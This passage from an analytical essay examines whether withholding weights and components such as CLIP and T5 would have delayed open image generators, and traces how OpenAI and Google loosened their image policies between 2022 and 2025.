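The groups that built image generators were not independent. Stability AI paid for the computing behind Stable Diffusion, DeepFloyd IF and LAION's copy of DALL-E 2, and several groups used the same data. Shared circumstances make a release by at least one group less likely than the formula implies. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a sponsor appears, and each of ten groups has a 20% chance of releasing a model if one does and no chance otherwise. Each group's overall chance is still 10%, but the chance of at least one release falls to about 45%.

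Other links between the groups worked in the opposite direction. Dayma started work because OpenAI had announced DALL-E, and LAION's founders met through Wang's attempt to copy it. The 10% figure is also far too low for 2022, when group after group released its weights. The 65% figure therefore illustrates how the curse works and does not estimate how likely an open generator was.

The groups did not all have the same goal. Mostaque was using the coming release to raise money, and his complaint about paternalism was a disagreement over values, so better estimates of the harm might not have changed his mind.

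Critics have questioned the theory too. *The Unilateralist's “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their principle. Deferring to others would also have stopped people who were right to act alone. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that the curse is not a flaw of collective action in general, because agents who know they may be wrong will act more cautiously.

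A cautious group in 2022 would have asked why OpenAI and Google had not released their weights, but it would have learned less from the answer than the theory supposes. Withholding the weights also suited a company that wanted to sell access to its model, so the labs' restraint was weak evidence that they thought a release would be dangerous.

### What the labs gave away

OpenAI and Google withheld their best generators but published papers about them. They also released two models that other groups used as components, OpenAI's CLIP and Google's language model T5. The table shows estimates of what would have happened to the main open models without each of these papers and models, assuming the others stayed public.

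| Open model | Without the labs' papers on their generators | Without CLIP's weights | Without T5's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQGAN-CLIP | Little change | Impossible in this form | No change |
| CogView | Little change | No change | No change |
| DALL-E mini | Probably not built | Slightly worse selection of pictures | No change |
| Copies of DALL-E 2 (LAION, Karlo) | Not built | Much later | No change |
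| Stable Diffusion 1 | Perhaps later, through its training data | Later, mainly through its training data | No change |
| DeepFloyd IF | Not built in this form | Later, through its training data | Later or weaker |

If the labs had published nothing about their generators, the direct copies would not have appeared in the form they did. But Stable Diffusion's method would have been much the same, because latent diffusion came first and Rombach's group could have kept training its own text encoder.

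The labs' papers may have helped Stable Diffusion most by inspiring the people who collected its training images. If OpenAI had not described DALL-E, Wang would have had nothing to copy, and the volunteers who founded LAION might have met later or not at all.

The labs also published earlier research not covered in the table. OpenAI's timeline of the work behind DALL-E 2 includes an April 2021 result in which diffusion models outperformed GANs, an older type of image generator. Keeping such research secret would probably have slowed everyone working on diffusion, including researchers at Google.

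CLIP's weights probably made the largest difference. Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd IF were trained on pairs that LAION had selected with CLIP. OpenAI had also published the method, so other groups could have trained a substitute. But training a good one requires a large set of well-matched pictures and captions, which is what LAION needed CLIP to collect. Volunteers would have had to start with the 10 million or so pairs in the public collections, train a weaker scoring model, and improve it in stages. That might have taken months or more than a year, and there is no good way to narrow the range.

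T5 mattered to fewer models. Without it, DeepFloyd could have used CLIP's text network, as Stable Diffusion did. DeepFloyd IF would then probably have been worse at lettering and positioning, its main strengths, judging by Google's tests of T5 and CLIP.

The OpenAI timeline lists DALL-E's announcement and CLIP's release as a single event. CLIP must have looked much safer to release than DALL-E, but it did more than any of the withheld models to help outsiders build their own generators. A lab that wanted to delay open generators would have had to consider withholding components like CLIP as well as the generator itself. Withholding them would have hindered other research, since researchers used CLIP for many purposes besides generating pictures. It would also achieve less today, since open models caught up with GPT-4o's image generator without a published design to follow.

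### Competition and the labs' later decisions

OpenAI removed the waiting list for DALL-E 2 on 28 September 2022, 37 days after Stable Diffusion became public. OpenAI had been widening access since May, which weakens the timing as evidence that it was reacting to Stable Diffusion. On 20 July, it promised in *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) to invite a million people over the following weeks. This much larger step came a month before Stable Diffusion's release and fit the plans for a summer launch that the press had reported in April.

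In September OpenAI attributed the opening to improved filters and what it had learned from users, and did not mention any rival. A company has reasons not to credit its competitors, so the omission proves little. Brundage's remark to Vox about rivals catching up concerned the preview in the spring. The Washington Post's reporter judged that newer companies had "eroded" OpenAI's ability to lead by example and forced debates it had hoped to postpone. One of those companies was Midjourney, which had opened its hosted generator in July with looser rules than OpenAI's. Stable Diffusion may have hastened the end of the waiting list, but it can't have caused the decision to open the service widely.

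OpenAI's rules on realistic faces followed a similar course. Its outside testers had recommended preventing DALL-E 2 from generating them at all. The company instead asked early users not to share such pictures online. It lifted that restriction in June, again before Stable Diffusion came out, and in September it let users edit photographs of real people. Mira Murati, then its chief technology officer, told The Washington Post that OpenAI made the June decision partly because it was confident it could intervene if something went wrong.

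Google later gave the public access to Imagen in stages, through its own servers. The Imagen paper had promised to look for a responsible way to open the model to outsiders, and Google may have been keeping that promise, responding to competitors, or both. Google stated no standard for release, so outsiders cannot tell whether the model had become safe enough or Google had become more willing to accept its faults. Competition may have pushed Google and OpenAI towards hosted access, but neither published the weights of Imagen or DALL-E 2.

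OpenAI loosened its rules again in March 2025, when it added image generation to GPT-4o. It had tried to stop DALL-E from producing any picture of a public figure, but the new generator could depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It could also draw hateful symbols in an educational or critical context. Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, explained the change in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (Jang, 2025). She wrote that AI lab employees should not decide what other people may create, and that blanket refusals ignore the everyday value users lose. Her argument resembles Mostaque's from 2022, but she did not mention Stable Diffusion or any other competitor.

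The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that rivals with fewer restrictions, such as xAI, might have put pressure on OpenAI. This is plausible, but xAI's generator was also a hosted model, so such pressure would be evidence of competition between closed services, not of the influence of open weights. OpenAI also kept or added some strict rules. At launch, it refused to imitate the style of living artists and did not let users edit realistic pictures of children. It would have had little reason to do either if it had simply been trying to match its most permissive rival.
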